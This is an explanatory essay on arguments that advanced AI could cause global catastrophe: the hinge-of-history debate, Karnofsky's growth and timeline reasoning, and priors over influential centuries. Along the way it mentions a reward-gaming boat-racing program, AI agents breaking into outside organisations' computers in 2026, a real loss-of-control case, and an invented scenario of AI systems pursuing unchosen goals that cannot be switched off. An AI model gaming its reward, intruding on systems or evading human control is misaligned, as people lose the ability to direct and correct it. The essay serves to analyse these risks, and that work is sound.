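# Arguments that advanced AI could cause catastrophe: the most important century, the unilateralist's curse, value lock-in and the security dilemma

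## What the arguments claim and the terms they use

People who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) poses a catastrophic risk believe that AI systems, if they keep growing more capable, could do harm on a global scale, and that humanity might never recover from the worst of it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Philosophers later gave it much of its vocabulary, and the people who build AI systems now argue about it too. The arguments have different starting points, so a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Some writers start from how much depends on the present century, and others from the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than its makers, the distrust between great powers, or how long a tyranny could last with machines to run it.

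For decades, it was mostly specialists who debated whether advanced AI could cause catastrophe. The debate spread well beyond them in 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight) broke into the computers of outside organisations, including a government agency. In September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, more than 20 countries signed an open letter insisting that AI remain under human control, and the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

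### The terms

In this literature, a catastrophe is global harm. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini apply the word to "globally devastating harm or threats to human existence, autonomy or potential". The Black Death would qualify as globally devastating harm. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) put its toll at 200 million people, which they equate to four billion deaths today.

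An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. The Black Death was not one, because the survivors' descendants recovered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002) by sorting risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal, local or global. Its intensity is endurable if people can recover from the harm or at least find ways to cope with it, and terminal if the harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Existential risks are both global and terminal. By contrast, a recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable.

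An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to a single person include a life sentence in prison, which leaves the prisoner alive but takes away the life he hoped for. Similarly, humanity would survive under a dictatorship that could never fall, but it would lose the future it hoped for.

The concept's boundaries are less clear than the grid suggests. The definition above counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe even if AI successors go on to lead splendid lives. Bostrom's definition in a later paper, *Existential Risk*, might not, because it refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge by the outlook at the time or by what actually follows. Suppose that a world regime takes power, every informed observer expects it to last for ever, and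 it collapses two hundred years later through a fluke. Its rise would be an existential catastrophe judged by the outlook at the time, but not judged by what followed. The definition above leans towards the second reading, which is awkward because nobody living through an existential catastrophe short of extinction could be sure that it was one.

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence could beat the grandmaster and also design a better weapon than an arms company and out-trade a hedge fund. This is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive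 tasks. Neither term implies a mind like ours. Bales and colleagues point out that the arguments don't depend on AI systems being conscious or having humanlike desires. The arguments require only systems that are very good at the tasks by which one gains power, which is why Bales and colleagues think "supercapability" would be the better word.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it can arise without malice. Bales and colleagues give the example of a program whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for in-game points, which seemed close enough to winning. The program learned to steer the boat in circles, collecting points endlessly without finishing the race.

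The term "misalignment" is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues define it broadly enough to include conflict with the values of society as a whole, so an AI system that faithfully helps a terrorist is misaligned even though it does what its user intends. In the chapters that follow, misalignment refers only to a system that departs from what its user intends, and harm done through an obedient system counts as misuse.

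The last term is the open-weight model, which is an AI model whose developer has published its weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Once they are published, anyone can run or alter the model and no one can recall it. Websites that host the weights can delete their own copies, but not those on private machines, and a user with some skill can remove the developer's safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and on a number of tests R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Bengio and colleagues also list benefits: researchers can inspect the model, and speakers of minority languages can adapt it at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. For arguments about catastrophe, the most important point is that everyone else has to live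 with one developer's decision to publish.

### Four jobs

The arguments are easier to judge once one asks what each is for. They do four different jobs.

Some of the arguments are about the stakes. The main one is the hinge-of-history claim, that people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than people at any other time. If this is true, a grave mistake now would do more harm than the same mistake in 1500 or 2500. The claim could be true even if no one is about to make such a mistake.

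Others are about the hazard, meaning the thing that could do the harm. One is about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can't restrain them. Another is about misuse, in which people use a capable, obedient system for a terrible purpose.

A further group of arguments tries to explain why people might fail to avoid a danger that everyone can see coming. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone. Harmful acts then happen too often, because it takes only one agent who overestimates the benefits to carry them out. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they all arm or race even though none wants conflict.

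Finally, value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or one regime permanently governs the future. Many regimes have hoped to achieve this, so anyone who argues that AI could cause lock-in has to explain why it would let one succeed.

An invented case shows how the arguments fit together. Five companies in two rival countries have each built a system that can run a ministry better than civil servants can. Engineers at all five have seen test results suggesting that the systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. Four companies keep their systems in the laboratory. The fifth interprets similar results more optimistically and sells its system to its government. The rival government fears falling behind and presses one of its own companies to do the same. Soon the systems run the tax offices, power grids and army supply lines of both countries. Ten years later they are steering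 both countries towards goals that no citizen chose. Nobody can switch them off without causing blackouts and hunger. Each system trains its successor to pursue the same goals, so the generation that let this happen has set the course for every later one.

Now take the pieces out in turn. Had the systems done as they were told, the two countries would have got faster tax offices. Had the fifth company held back and the governments trusted each other, the story would have ended with a worrying file of test results. Had people been able to pull the plug after one bad winter, they might have suffered a catastrophe, but one that ends. The stakes behave differently. Deny that this generation has any special influence and every event in the story can still happen; what weakens is the case for ranking its prevention above everything else people could be working on. (The stakes and permanence aren't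 fully separable, either. If lock-in becomes possible for the first time this century, that is itself a reason to think the century unusually influential.)

So an argument of one kind proves little on its own. Showing that we live at the hinge of history doesn't show that AI is dangerous, because a pivotal time can turn out well. Countries compete for Olympic medals without putting humanity at risk, so evidence that states are racing establishes a danger only if what they are racing towards is dangerous.

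Any one of the hazards, by contrast, would be enough for a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point in reply to the hope that alignment would remove the danger. If AGI gave its holder a decisive advantage over everyone else, a group in control of a perfectly aligned AGI could use it to dominate the world. Preventing this once would not rule it out later, because the technology, the institutions and the people in charge all change. Showing that alignment is easy therefore answers the argument from loss of control but not the argument from misuse, which may even become stronger, since a tyrant would presumably prefer a reliable system. Showing that companies and governments will catch dangerous systems in time would weaken the overall case more, because that reply applies to every hazard.

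### Two published ways of dividing the subject

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) divide the risks differently, by cause, and note that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list. Malicious use, where people set out to do harm with AI, is the intentional cause. The AI race is the environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them, though this is in no one's interest. Organisational risks are the accidental cause, which they compare to the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. Rogue AIs are the internal cause, where people try to control a technology more intelligent than they are.

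That scheme is sensible for its purpose, which was to show what to fix. It matches each cause with remedies, such as restricting access to the most dangerous models to prevent malicious use, or requiring outside audits of careless organisations. It works less well for checking whether an argument succeeds, because one heading can cover claims that play different roles in an argument. Under malicious use, for instance, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a research team that publishes a biology model in the hope of saving lives, and someone else turns it into a weapon. The least cautious of several groups has decided for all of them, which is the unilateralist's curse, a failure to prevent harm. The same heading covers the use of surveillance and censorship to concentrate power irreversibly, which is partly a claim about permanence. The race heading covers both the pressure to cut corners and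 a separate hazard, automated warfare in which accidents escalate before anyone can intervene.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the stakes in their introduction, not under a separate heading. They trace the acceleration of economic growth over human history and remark that the coming period could be the most impactful ever and "could also be the last". Evidence for the first claim isn't evidence for the second.

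Conversely, their accidental category does not correspond to any single one of the four jobs. A laboratory that leaks a dangerous model and suppresses its staff's concerns contributes to both the hazard and the failure to prevent it. Sorting by job therefore makes it easy to overlook mundane institutional carelessness, which has caused many disasters.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, divide the risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. They class loss of control as a malfunction, along with chatbots making things up, but their definition of it is much more severe. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to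 use it that way, and people would have to have deployed them somewhere that gives them the opportunity.

Of the four jobs, this treatment covers more than hazard, which is where capability and propensity fit. Deployment mostly concerns prevention, and Bengio and colleagues trace it to economic incentives and strategic pressures. The definition's clause about regaining control brings in something close to permanence without a separate argument. Only the stakes are missing, as one would expect from an assessment that makes no policy recommendations. Experts disagree about all three conditions, that is, about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

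Writers also differ on how to separate misuse from other AI risks. Bales and colleagues set misuse aside to study risks intrinsic to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues allow that someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. In that case misuse causes the loss of control, and a defence against only one of the two may fail.

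Definitions of loss of control have since shifted. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. In September Bengio, by then also co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, stated that all three conditions had come together over the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). But the panel's definition is broader than the February report's. It covers any case in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they eventually stop it, as they did in the summer's best-known case. Bengio's statement is therefore evidence about the hazard, but not evidence that a loss of control would be permanent.

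## The case that this century is the most important in history

The hinge-of-history claim goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and for that reason he thought our effect on future generations was the most important part of moral theory. In *On What Matters* (2011) he pointed out that the world had never changed so fast and people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he argued, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union he went further. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings, in which case only we can start a galaxy-wide civilisation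 and this may be the critical period in the history of the universe.

Parfit asserted all this without arguing for it in print, as the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* The talk contains one short argument, that an asteroid or another disaster could wipe out a species living on one planet, so the danger will fall once people have settled several. That would make the next few centuries dangerous, but it doesn't single out this century or involve AI.

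In *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), Holden Karnofsky tried to argue more fully for the narrower claim that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity because of AI. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, which funds riskier projects. He explained in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* that Open Philanthropy was already making very large decisions on that assumption, but nobody had written the reasoning down in one place where sceptics could attack it.

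His case depends on four premises: the long-run future could be vast, AI that automates research could bring it about quickly, such AI will probably arrive this century, and what people do around the time it arrives could shape everything afterwards.

### A vast future, reached quickly

Technology tends to give people more control over their surroundings. Karnofsky thinks that with enough control, a civilisation could fill the galaxy and last for billions of years. His main example is "digital people", conscious minds made of software that anyone with the right computer could copy, speed up or slow down. Digital people might live without disease or poverty, or under rulers who control every detail of their virtual world.

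Karnofsky begins this argument in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, and the title is his answer to people who find the argument too strange. Even if expansion through the galaxy were still 100,000 years away, we would be living in the brief period between a nearly lifeless galaxy and a populated one. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks nobody could live at so special a time, but it doesn't help single out this century, because 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries.

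Karnofsky supports the second premise with a feedback loop. Through most of history, more resources meant more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. In his toy example, eight people live on eight units of food, and each has an idea that raises food output by half. Together, the eight ideas multiply output by 1.5⁸, or about 26. That feeds 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth began to level off and extra resources started to make people richer instead of more numerous.

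AI could restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky imagines a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), one or more AI systems that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. PASTA could be narrower than AGI. A collection of specialised systems would qualify, with some writing papers, others checking them and others allocating the work, as long as no essential step needed a person. Computers already help with research, but people remain the bottleneck, and their number grows slowly. With PASTA, more resources would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, including ideas for making AI systems more cheaply.

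Karnofsky reports that in a standard economic growth model, productivity goes to infinity this century if innovation is fully automated. Since real productivity can't become infinite, he takes the result to mean that growth would be as fast as possible until it reached physical limits.

### The growth calculation

This sounds absurd to anyone used to an economy that grows by 2 or 3% a year. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that even 2% annual growth would lead to absurd results if it continued long enough.

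An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it will have doubled 234 times, and its size will have grown by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy from a high figure for the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the sun, which weighs about 2 × 10³⁰ kg. He assumes that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element, at 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg per atom. Both choices raise the count, but it still comes to only 5.4 × 10⁶⁹, so each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy. Importing atoms wouldn't help, because nobody could reach another large galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling far faster than light. Karnofsky also cites a similar calculation for energy, in which growth reaches its limit even sooner. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, humanity will need the output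 of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

One objection is that economic value could perhaps keep rising without using more matter, since a good song takes no more atoms than a bad one. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with extremely generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having that year. He calculates that at 2% annual growth the economy would reach this level in about 9,150 years, though the correct figure is nearer 9,000 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year. After another 1,200 years of growth at that rate, each of those atom-sized people would need a year some 20 billion times better still.

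Karnofsky asks why anyone would expect a trend that is a couple of hundred years old to last for another ten thousand. He doesn't claim to have proved that it can't, but it's hard to think of a good reason why it would. So growth at the present rate is almost certainly a brief episode. Ours is one of the two fastest-growing centuries so far, and it will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest of all time.

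That makes our period unusual, but it doesn't make this century the decisive one. The limit is 82 centuries away, and before then growth could stagnate or be ended by a catastrophe. It could also speed up and reach the limit early, since an economy that doubled every year could keep growing for at most about 250 years. The arithmetic doesn't involve AI, and someone who expects growth to slow gradually over the next two thousand years can accept all of it.

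Fast growth also does not imply that anyone can control its direction. A Lancashire weaver in 1800 lived near the start of the fastest growth in history but had no say in where it led.

To argue that an explosion is likely, and not merely possible, Karnofsky supplements the calculation with the longer record, in which growth has mostly accelerated. A model that David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted to that record projects that growth will explode between 2043 and 2065. But Roodman warns readers to take the projection loosely, partly because the model can't fully accommodate a jump as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. The acceleration also seems to have stopped about 200 years ago. Karnofsky suggests that this pause may be a "blip", though he admits that steady growth makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI before 2036. His argument therefore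 depends mostly on the premise about AI.

### When the AI might arrive

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the industrial revolution did. He has PASTA in mind. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he estimated a more than 10% chance that such AI would be developed by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

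He based these mainly on a comparison with brains. When he wrote, no AI model had performed even 1% as much computation as a human brain, because until recently nobody could afford it. Models were about to pass that level, and by the end of the century developers might be able to afford as many computations as all the animal brains in evolutionary history have performed. He also cited a survey of AI researchers whose answers broadly matched his.

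As a check, Karnofsky used an Open Philanthropy estimate based almost entirely on how long and how hard people have tried to build AI. This is like predicting tomorrow's sunrise only from the number of days on which the sun has risen. If researchers had failed for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But the field dates from 1956, so the record of failure is short, and the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. This method gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky says that these figures are not much lower than his own. This understates the gap, since his figure for 2060 is nearly four times as high. Still, the check shows that his forecast isn't outlandish before one considers evidence specific to AI.

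Forecasts made in 2026 mostly give earlier dates, but they don't all concern the same milestone. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second milestone is harder to reach, partly because the system must also be able to physically assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

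The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), uses a more demanding standard, under which an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures together imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is close to Karnofsky's 2021 curve but for a system that may be harder to build. The institute has also warned, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

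In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete at a given success rate doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that trend continued, a system that can handle two days of work would be followed a year later by one that can handle about two and a half to three weeks. To predict from this rate when AI could run a research programme without people, a forecaster must also decide how long a task it would need to manage first.

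None of these is a forecast of PASTA. PASTA could arrive before the institute's AGI if a group of specialist systems transformed chemistry and chip design while good barristers still outperformed every one of them. A system could also assemble the model car and pass Metaculus's other tests without being able to run a laboratory. The forecasts of October 2032 and 2050 therefore differ partly because people are forecasting different things and partly because they disagree about the pace of progress. Even on the later forecast, AGI is more likely than not this century, so Karnofsky's third premise looks at least as strong now as it did in 2021.

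### What "most important" means

PASTA's arrival in 2045 would make this the most important century only if the choices people made at the time had lasting effects.

Karnofsky offers two ways this could happen. In one, the first digital people might copy themselves faster than ordinary humans could follow, so much would depend on who they were and what conditions they lived in. In the other, AI systems with their own objectives might expand across the galaxy, permanently ending the chance for anything like humans to be in charge. Earlier generations also affected the future, but he thinks their influence was too chaotic for them to predict where it would lead. How permanent the results could be depends on value lock-in, which a later chapter covers.

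He is least sure of this fourth premise. People alive now can have a huge impact, he writes, only if they understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions. Many actions could make things better or worse, and it is hard to tell which. So he ends the series with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action. He asks readers to take steps that look good on almost any view, and otherwise to prepare to act later.

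In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he gives the phrase two meanings. In the weaker sense, this is the most important century for humanity, because it brings the transition to a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force, and because it is our chance to shape that transition. In the stronger sense, it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because it produces stable civilisations with locked-in values that last for billions of years. If something like PASTA is developed this century, he thinks the weaker claim has at least a 50% chance of being true and the stronger claim at least 25%. Multiplied by his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, these come to about one in three and one in six, close to the 15 to 30% range he quotes elsewhere.

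He then concedes that the phrase "most important century" is largely a wake-up call and could be false. Something even more remarkable might happen five billion years from now, for example, but he would still think the general idea of the series was right in important ways.

Critics have objected that nobody could test such a claim. Comparing two centuries requires a measure of importance, or at least a criterion that doesn't mention the facts of this one, and Karnofsky supplies neither. His weaker sense of "most important" includes the transition he expects this century to bring, so the definition isn't independent of the argument. The phrase is also loose enough to attract readers who would reject most of the exact claims it might stand for. If the headline claim can be false without harming the thesis, it's hard to see what would count against the thesis.

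The best reply is that the premises are more precise than the title. If people still do most of the research in 2100, Karnofsky's central forecast will have failed. If AI takes over research and the world economy still grows by only 2% a year, he will have been wrong about the feedback loop. Much of the practical advice would also hold if this century were not the most important, since an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution would deserve preparation even if a bigger one were due in 2300.

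That reply keeps the premises but drops the claim that this century is the most important, and some decisions depend on that claim. A philanthropist choosing between spending her money now and investing it for a successor who might have better opportunities needs to know whether this century offers more influence than later ones, not just whether it is extremely important. Her choice also depends on how unlikely any particular century is to be the most important, which the next chapter discusses.

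### A version without the superlative

In 2020, MacAskill thought the hinge-of-history claim was probably false. His later case for urgent preparation, written with Moorhouse, does not depend on the claim. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. New technologies and political developments would then force a series of important, hard-to-reverse decisions, which they call "grand challenges". Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare might matter morally.

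An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Despite their paper's title, MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't require one. They consider a world where AI never improves its own software in this way, computing power soon stops growing, and algorithmic efficiency improves more slowly than before. They still expect something like a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and a later chapter covers the evidence on how far AI can already do research.

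The history of nuclear weapons illustrates why speed would matter. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years later, in 1968. At ten times the pace, they would have had a little over two years to reach that agreement, while several other inventions of similar importance arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse count better collective decision-making among the opportunities that AI could bring, so governments might speed up as well. But a treaty would still be delayed by the slowest government whose signature it needs, while a laboratory can adopt a new research tool as soon as it works.

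## The case against a uniquely influential century

Suppose the philanthropist deciding whether to give now or invest cares most about the long-run future. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund left to people who share her values would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. MacAskill calculates that its share of the world economy would grow about sevenfold if the return beat economic growth by one percentage point. She would lose little by waiting, since two centuries are a tiny part of a future that may last billions of years. So she needs a strong reason to spend now, and the best would be that money can do far more good in this century than in later ones.

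MacAskill doubts that this century is uniquely influential. He first argued this in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and rewrote the argument as a chapter for a 2022 book on Parfit's legacy.

### Influence, and why ours might be great

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do at that time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. The expected good is the good of each possible result, weighted by its probability and added up. Investing includes putting money in a fund and spending time recruiting more people who want to help everyone impartially.

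Influence in this sense depends on what people know, not on what they actually do. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all later history, but had no way of finding that out, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had great influence even if they never tried.

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that could support the hinge-of-history claim. One is the "time of perils", a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have the wisdom to handle it, and the danger will pass once they acquire that wisdom or settle other planets. For the view to support the claim, the danger must be temporary, because humanity would have no long future to protect if it stayed high for ever. People must also be able to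 reduce the danger, or knowing about it would not help them decide what to do.

The other worldview is value lock-in, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, an AI system that can improve itself might become more intelligent than all of humanity combined within days or weeks. Its goals, or those of whoever controlled it, would then determine everything that followed.

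William MacAskill's "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. "Very most" could mean the top million.

### The low prior

A prior is the probability one gives to a claim before considering the evidence. MacAskill sets his prior using the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. By this reasoning, someone in Scotland who knows only that it has 5.4 million people should put his chance of being one of its 100 funniest at 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, that chance falls to about one in a million trillion.

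Evidence can raise a low prior, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and by convention 100 counts as "decisive". Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. The evidence for both worldviews consists of informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill can't see why these should count for more than a well-run trial.

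He also finds the claim "fishy", which is different from finding it improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but seeing one is no reason for suspicion. Someone who sees the cards in perfect order, though, should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most influential moment ever should suspect their reasoning. Events around them are vivid, and those who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to overstate it. Li Si, an adviser to the Qin ruler who was about to unify China, called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages". It was influential, since emperors ruled China until 1912, but it wasn't the most influential time in history.

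The 2019 post puts a number on this suspicion. MacAskill guesses that people at an ordinary time would have at least a 1% chance of seeing what looks like strong evidence that theirs was the hinge, because so many of them lived through the birth of a religion, the Reformation or a world war. If so, the Bayes factor is at most 100. That would raise a prior of one in 100,000, which he used in the post, only to one in 1,000. His own credence after weighing everything was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said that the range felt "very made-up". (By 2025 he estimated that this century would settle much of the variation in how well the future could go, a view that belongs with the later chapter on lock-in.)

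### How much depends on the prior

Here is an illustration with invented but not unreasonable numbers. The Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion years, or 10 million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the hinge, the prior for ours is one in 10 million. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the Bayes factor has to be

9,999,999 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 million.

A different prior gives earlier centuries more weight. Our species is about 3,000 centuries old, so this is century 3,000, and the prior for this and each later century k is proportional to 1/k. The terms from 3,000 to 10 million add up to about 8.1, which makes the prior for this century (1/3,000) ÷ 8.1, or about one in 24,000. The Bayes factor needed for a 10% credence drops to about 2,700. Changing the prior makes the required evidence 400 times weaker, without any new information about AI or nuclear weapons.

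The philosopher Toby Ord made this kind of objection in a comment on the 2019 post. He thought MacAskill's argument depended mostly on the prior, and that a uniform prior was the wrong choice. He argued that early centuries deserve more weight because extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and an early one prevents any later one. As an example, he used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Ord counted 2,000 centuries of human history, so the chance of a pivotal event in the next one is about one in 2,000. He then argued for counting people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about one in 20.

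Under Laplace's rule, the prior falls as 1/k², faster than in the illustration above. The table compares the four priors, counting this century as the 3,000th in every row except the last.

| Prior | Chance for this century | Bayes factor needed for 10% | Credence if the Bayes factor is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 10 million centuries | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 million | 0.001% |
| Falls as 1/k | 1 in 24,000 | 2,700 | 0.4% |
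| Falls as 1/k² | 1 in 3,000 | 330 | 3% |
| Ord's, counted by people | 1 in 20 | 2 | 84% |

The same "decisive" evidence leaves one person almost certain that this century isn't the hinge and another thinking it probably is. The last row makes Ord's side look stronger than it is, however, because his figure is the chance that a pivotal event happens, while MacAskill's is the chance that money does the most good now. A lock-in that nobody could affect would count toward Ord's figure but not MacAskill's.

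MacAskill also objected that, by Laplace's rule, the first person who ever lived should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if he knew that billions would follow. He added that the rule's answer depends on the starting date, which could be the origin of our species or the start of the industrial revolution. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones, which isn't true of strength. He thought the uniform prior proved too much, since it implied almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. But he admitted that his own prior gave only a one in 2,001 chance of humanity getting this far without a pivotal event.

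Both priors have problems, but MacAskill and Ord agree that early times deserve some extra weight. MacAskill prefers to treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than build them into the prior, and calls Ord's prior "a red herring". The strength of these reasons matters much more than whether they count as prior or evidence, because a consideration that multiplies the odds by 1,000 has the same effect on the result either way.

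### Early people and short futures

MacAskill grants two of them, the first being that everyone still lives on one planet. Besides Parfit's point about disasters, this means that a given sum is a large share of all resources, and that anyone can reach almost anyone else immediately. A message could take 100,000 years to cross a civilisation spread across the galaxy. He thinks living on one planet should move us substantially towards the hinge claim, but he warns against exaggerating its importance. Large asteroids pose a tiny risk, a hostile superintelligence could follow people to a second planet, and humanity may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years.

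The second argument, which he considers the strongest on the other side, starts, like Karnofsky's, from the claim that current growth is too fast to last. The faster people explore possible inventions, the more likely they are to find a decisive one. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth, he writes, we should be at least 10% confident that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, though, that 10% gives each century only a 0.1% chance.

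This concession undercuts MacAskill's earlier point about informal arguments. Under the uniform prior in the illustration, the chance that the hinge falls within a given 10,000 years is one in 100,000. Raising that to 10% requires a Bayes factor of about 11,000, and he accepts the increase because of an argument about growth that is no more rigorous than the ones he rejects. If one informal argument can justify an update that large, he can't dismiss the others just by comparing them with a clinical trial.

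The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that the suspicious thing is how early in history we seem to live. If humanity has a vast future, anyone alive today is among its very first members, which is already an astonishing coincidence. If a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive now, being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Someone who finds such coincidences too unlikely to believe should conclude that the future is short or that we live in a simulation of early history, rather than that early people lack influence.

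Shlegeris adds that the argument also counts against saving. If invested money can grow for centuries, the first people able to invest have an opportunity that almost nobody after them will have. They are exceptional too, so a prior against being exceptional weakens the case for patient investment as much as the case for urgent spending. This seems right, so waiting needs a different justification.

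Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects instead that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast future. If we knew that version was true, we would know that humanity survives and would not need to worry about extinction, whereas for Parfit the hinge was a time when survival was in doubt. The definition could instead require only that the expected number of future people be vast, but then the prior is no longer tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10 million more follow. If this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those that remain, so the prior is at least 10%, not the one in 9 million that the expected number of centuries might suggest. The correct prior is the expected value of 1/N, where N is the number of centuries, not 1 divided by the expected value of N.

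William Kiely had raised a similar point under the 2019 post. MacAskill accepted the arithmetic, but answered that being the most influential people in a doomed world has little value. He argued that the futures that matter are the long ones, and that the prior is still low in those. Kiely replied that some worlds are doomed only because people fail at a challenge they could have met. Kiely is right, because if people could have saved such a world, their choices were important even though its future was short.

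Still, most people who believe this century is uniquely influential can't avoid MacAskill's low prior this way. They think that humanity has a decent chance of surviving, and that if it does, its descendants will owe their existence to what people do now. That is a claim about long futures, where the low prior applies in full.

### The trend towards more influence

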